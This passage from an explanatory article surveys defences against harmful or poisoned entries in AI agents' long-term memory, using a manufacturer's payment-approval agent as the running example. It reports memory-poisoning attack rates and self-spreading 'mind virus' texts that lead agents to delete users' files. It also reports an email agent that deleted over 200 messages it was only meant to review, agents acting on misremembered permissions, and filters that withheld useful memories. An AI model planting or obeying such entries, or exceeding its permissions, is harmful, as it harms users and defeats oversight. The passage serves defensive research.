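| Delete after 90 days without retrieval | Survives as long as held payments keep bringing it up | Has a 78% chance of disappearing after the first 90 days |

The first rule reduces the danger by deleting the payment-hold entry, which would otherwise have a 71% chance of causing a release within a year at 100 invoices a week. But the rule also deletes the fraud lesson.

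The second rule can do worse, deleting the useful entry and keeping the harmful one. If nobody holds a payment for 90 days, it deletes both. But if one held payment a week arrives while the approver is at her desk, searches will keep returning the harmful entry because it is about payment holds, and each retrieval restarts its 90 days.

The manufacturer can avoid this by copying the lessons it wants to keep into a file that doesn't expire. Its task is then to recognize good entries instead of finding bad ones. Someone would still have to review the expiring entries, perhaps 40 a week, and might save the payment-hold entry because it sounds sensible. The agent could also relearn the same lesson from its old logs, unless those expire too.

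A reset is more drastic. Redwood Research points out that a developer can almost always return an AI system to its initial state, which was not badly misaligned. Deleting the whole memory would remove the payment-hold entry, any duplicates and any notes that are harmful only together, but also everything else the agent had learned about its suppliers.

Selective deletion can do less harm to the agent's work. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) compared memory designs in 100 scenarios with 1,118 entries, 409 of them deliberately poisoned. A memory that kept everything retained all the poisoned entries, while one that scored entries and controlled how long they lasted retained almost none and completed the most tasks. However, the poisoned entries influenced the agent's work, which a dormant entry has not yet done.

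### Making suspicious entries fade

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes DREAM, a method that makes suspicious entries harder to retrieve instead of deleting them. DREAM multiplies each entry's similarity score by a weight between 0 and 1. Between tasks, it adds a little random noise to every embedding and measures how well each entry withstands the noise. Planted entries tend to be more fragile, so DREAM treats entries that score far below average on this test as suspicious.

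An entry regains weight only if it passes this check and has a trust score above 0.5. Otherwise, its weight *w* shrinks at each update:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) × exp(−λ₀ (1 + *k* *s*)(1 − *c*))

Here *s* is the entry's suspicion score and *c* its trust score, both from 0 to 1, while λ₀ and *k* are settings. The program updates the trust score only when a search returns the entry, and it gives more credit when the task succeeds.

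The paper compares DREAM with an auditor model that cleans retrieved entries and with A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that different entries lead to. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with GPT-5.4-mini. One attack used hidden trigger phrases, and the other planted entries through ordinary-looking requests.

| Defence | Trigger phrases, health records | Trigger phrases, general questions | Ordinary requests, health records | Ordinary requests, general questions |
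|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 60.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Auditor model | 100.0 | 21.5 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| A-MemGuard | 65.2 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 68.6 |
| DREAM | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 12.0 |

DREAM also had the highest accuracy in all four tests. For a batch of ten queries, it used 27% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the auditor and 38% fewer than A-MemGuard. But its results depend heavily on its settings. In the health-records test with trigger phrases, about 2% of attacks succeeded with λ₀ at 0.6, 99% at 0.7 or 0.8, and under 1% at 0.9. An operator who doesn't know what the attacks look like would have trouble choosing a safe value.

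DREAM is also less suited to entries that nobody planted. The payment-hold entry is an ordinary sentence, so there is no reason to expect its embedding to be fragile. Its trust may even rise each time a search returns it for a held payment and the agent handles the payment correctly. The lesson about bank details cannot gain trust this way. If it started with no trust and no suspicion, the health-records settings would leave it with 67% of its weight after one update and 2% after ten. Harmless entries as a group kept nearly full weight in the paper's tests, so they presumably started with some trust.

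Average accuracy may not reveal a loss like this. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations with no attack. They used at most 4.5% more tokens and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. But one defence, a filter that judged each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer checked a sample of 50 removals and found that the memory's content justified only 2. Most withheld memories evidently made no difference to the answer, but the manufacturer would notice that a fraud lesson was missing only when a fraudster wrote.

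Filters on memory writes can also be too strict. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a filter rejected all 23 entries that the agent tried to store, which left the memory free of poison but empty.

### Separate stores and sessions without memory

Redwood Research also suggests running several independent memory stores, or running some instances of the agent without memory. If each of the manufacturer's four plants had its own agent and store, the payment-hold entry would affect only one plant. But each agent would learn only from its own plant, so if one plant faced a fraud attempt, the agents at the other three would not learn from it.

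Separation works only if the agents have no other way to share notes. Redwood Research counts shared code and workplace chat as possible forms of long-term memory. In experiments by Das, Tay and colleagues, agents without a memory tool left their goals in ordinary files.

Using an agent without memory is most practical when it is limited to a few sensitive decisions. The manufacturer could let the agent use its memory for ordinary invoices and send every held payment to a separate instance that sees only the invoice and the company's payment policy. That instance would never receive the payment-hold entry, so it could not follow it. It would also lack useful notes about holds, so someone would have to write those into the policy.

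### Protecting the identity file

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Mind Viruses* on the risk of letting agents edit their own identity files. They paired agents for short conversations and wiped each agent's context between sessions, so ideas could persist only in files. An automatic search had produced texts that persuaded agents to take an action, such as deleting a user's files, and to pass the text on.

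Most agents that adopted such a text saved it in SOUL.md, their identity file. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of cases. Agents that saved the text in other files did so in 17%, mainly because they often didn't try to pass it on. The agents chose where to save the text, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much write-protecting SOUL.md would help, but it suggests that an idea spreads less well if it can't enter the identity file.

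Write protection prevents the agent from improving its own instructions, and a person has to approve each change. It also preserves rules that the operator cares about. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in The San Francisco Standard about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when it compressed its context, then deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review. A protected file that loads every time would have kept the instruction in its context.

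The payment-hold entry would be unaffected, because it is in the agent's working notes. Protecting those notes too would stop the agent from learning.

### Would a warning help against quiet entries?

Papadopoulos and colleagues also added a paragraph to SOUL.md that warned of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves", which made agents almost completely immune. The protection held even when the researchers reran their search to find texts that could overcome it. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

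This is a strong result for one paragraph, but it may not carry over to quiet entries. A text that spreads through these agents has to get each one to save it and pass it on, and a warned agent can watch for that. The search for a better text could change the wording, but a text that didn't get agents to copy it would stop spreading. The payment-hold entry doesn't ask the agent to copy anything. It is also in the agent's own notes, whereas the texts in the experiment came from another agent.

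A broader warning might do more. After a warned partner helped one agent clean its file, the agent wrote itself the rule "Assume my own files can be compromised". That rule would apply to the payment-hold entry, but the experiment did not test whether the rule changed how the agent used ordinary notes. In the study by Dabas and colleagues, instructing GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced their influence, but much of it remained.

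Training could make this caution more reliable. The agent would learn to treat an instruction from an earlier session as a claim and ask who made it, what evidence supports it and which cases it covers. Redwood Research suggests training AI systems to be honest and to follow fixed rules, a related approach that could limit the spread of misaligned values through memory. The warning in *Mind Viruses* was only a prompt, so it doesn't show how well such training would work.

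An agent that doubted every note would lose much of the benefit of having a memory. A more sensible rule would be to doubt notes that remove a safeguard more than notes that add one. The payment-hold entry removes a check, while the fraud lesson adds a phone call, which takes only a few minutes if it turns out to be unnecessary. But this rule would miss a sentence such as "The haulage contractor is in effect part of the company", which removes a safeguard without mentioning one.

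### Records of where an entry came from

A memory store can record the source of each entry and give untrusted sources less influence, which works well against some attacks. *Forget to Improve* (2026) tested a memory of limited size that kept the highest-scoring entries. When the score reflected only usefulness, about 80% of attacks succeeded, which was no better than keeping everything. Adding each entry's origin to the score reduced the success rate to zero.

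The protection fails when a trusted intermediary passes the content on. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attack success returned to 100% when poisoned content came through a tool the agent trusted. The remedy is to keep the original source's label on the content through every step, which the paper describes as hard and leaves to future work. A purchasing agent is such an intermediary because it reads suppliers' emails and writes notes in its own name. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that once a rewritten note has lost its source, checking the wording can't recover that source.

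Distrusting a channel can also make an agent less accurate when the channel carries true corrections. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, average accuracy on questions with conflicting evidence fell from 100% to 54% when true corrections came through a low-trust channel. A supplier's email about its own new address is a correction of this kind.

Records of origin help less when the agent wrote the entry itself. The payment-hold entry comes from a trusted agent that drew on two accurate notes, so a filter that checks only the source would accept it. Cerruti and colleagues make the same point about permissions, which can have a correct source but the wrong scope or period. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *MemSecBench*) reports that in simulations of agents reading their own notes, source marks changed nothing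 unless they correlated with the truth. The manufacturer's good and bad lessons both carry the mark "written by the agent", so the mark can't distinguish them.

### Checking the memory against a fixed record

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called SSGM, in which a separate program stands between the agent and its memory. The program rejects any new entry that contradicts a protected set of core facts. When the agent searches, the program filters out entries that the user isn't allowed to see or that no search has returned for too long. It also keeps an unalterable log of the original events and regularly uses it to correct the working memory.

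Lam and colleagues argue that this limits drift. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, then *T* rewritings can add up to *T*ε. If the program corrects the memory every *N* rewritings, new errors can reach only about *N*ε before the next correction. With weekly rewriting and a correction every four weeks, the limit after a year would be 4ε instead of 52ε, plus whatever errors the corrections leave behind.

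The argument assumes that the corrections work, but Lam and colleagues leave testing their framework to future research. They also measure drift by the similarity between embeddings, which might barely change when "this once" is lost. They expect the checks to slow the agent down and sometimes to reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address. The filter for unused entries would also tend to withhold the fraud lesson.

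The core facts have to be protected from the agent. When Chen, Chen and colleagues instead admitted new notes based on their consistency, the check reinforced a false majority, and more than 99% of the store ended up false.

Cerruti and colleagues tested something close to SSGM's corrections, and the errors in their tests arose without an attacker. In one of their purchasing cases, an approver allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then restricts the permission to lunches. A business database later lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The agent's memory records this label as a permission, so the agent orders refreshments.

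One model kept the memory and another acted on it. The table gives the percentage of unauthorized requests that the second model carried out and the percentage of authorized requests that it carried out as it should. All four versions stored permissions as structured records.

| How the first model kept the memory | Purchasing, unauthorized | Purchasing, authorized | Cybersecurity, unauthorized | Cybersecurity, authorized |
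|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated it step by step | 26.6 | 96.2 | 10.5 | 88.4 |
| Same, with an instruction to record only permissions from approvers | 8.5 | 98.5 | 20.4 | 78.7 |
| Rebuilt it from the full history every three steps | 5.6 | 96.6 | 6.6 | 92.7 |
| Wrote it once from the full history | 1.5 | 98.7 | 0.6 | 94.9 |

Rebuilding reduced the harm without blocking legitimate work, although the first model had to read up to three times as much text. The instruction helped in purchasing but made both results worse in cybersecurity. Timing also mattered in a small purchasing test, where 2.5% of unauthorized requests succeeded when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% succeeded when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

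A rebuild would give the purchasing agent its two March notes again, including the director's "this once". The agent might still draw the wrong lesson, but the results suggest that this is less likely when a model is given the whole history. But the histories in the experiment had at most 18 parts, and a year of the manufacturer's logs would be much longer and more expensive to reread.

### Checking at the moment of action

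The manufacturer can also leave the entry alone and check the payment before it is released. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a check just before the agent uses a tool. The program identifies what the action would do, such as reading a page, making a purchase or changing a password, and which memories support it. A memory can't give the action more authority than the memory's original source had, however much the agent has rewritten the memory.

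If the purchasing agent tried to release a payment while the approver was away, the program would trace the permission to the note of 19 March. The finance director allowed one release, which the agent has already made, so the program would block the payment or ask her. Nobody has to foresee the trigger situation, because the check runs whenever the agent tries to release a payment.

Cerruti and colleagues' results support checking the original permission instead of the agent's version of it. When the memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the acting model carried it out in 99.0% of trials. Correcting the memory while changing nothing else stopped almost all of these unauthorized actions.

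The time this check takes depends on how many actions the manufacturer applies it to. With about one held payment a week, a person could confirm every release in a few minutes. Confirming all 100 weekly invoices would remove much of the reason for having the agent. The check also can't easily cover actions that look routine, such as attaching the wrong price list to an email.

Redwood Research suggests having a copy of the model monitor the agent without access to its memories. The payment-hold entry couldn't persuade this monitor, which would see only an agent releasing a held payment without approval. But the monitor might also miss a bad action for lack of context, and it needs more compute because it can't reuse the agent's processing. Redwood still thinks that such a monitor, repeated audits and help from the AI system itself may remove much of the risk with little loss of ability. It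 does not make the same claim for separate stores, deletion or resets.

A developer can also design controls on the assumption that the agent is trying to get around them. Redwood Research argues that if those controls work, they also protect against an agent whose memory has changed its values. The manufacturer could, for example, require the approver's own login to release a payment. Legitimate payments would then wait whenever she was away, and the manufacturer has already lost a supplier to such a delay, so it would need to authorize a second person to approve releases in her absence.
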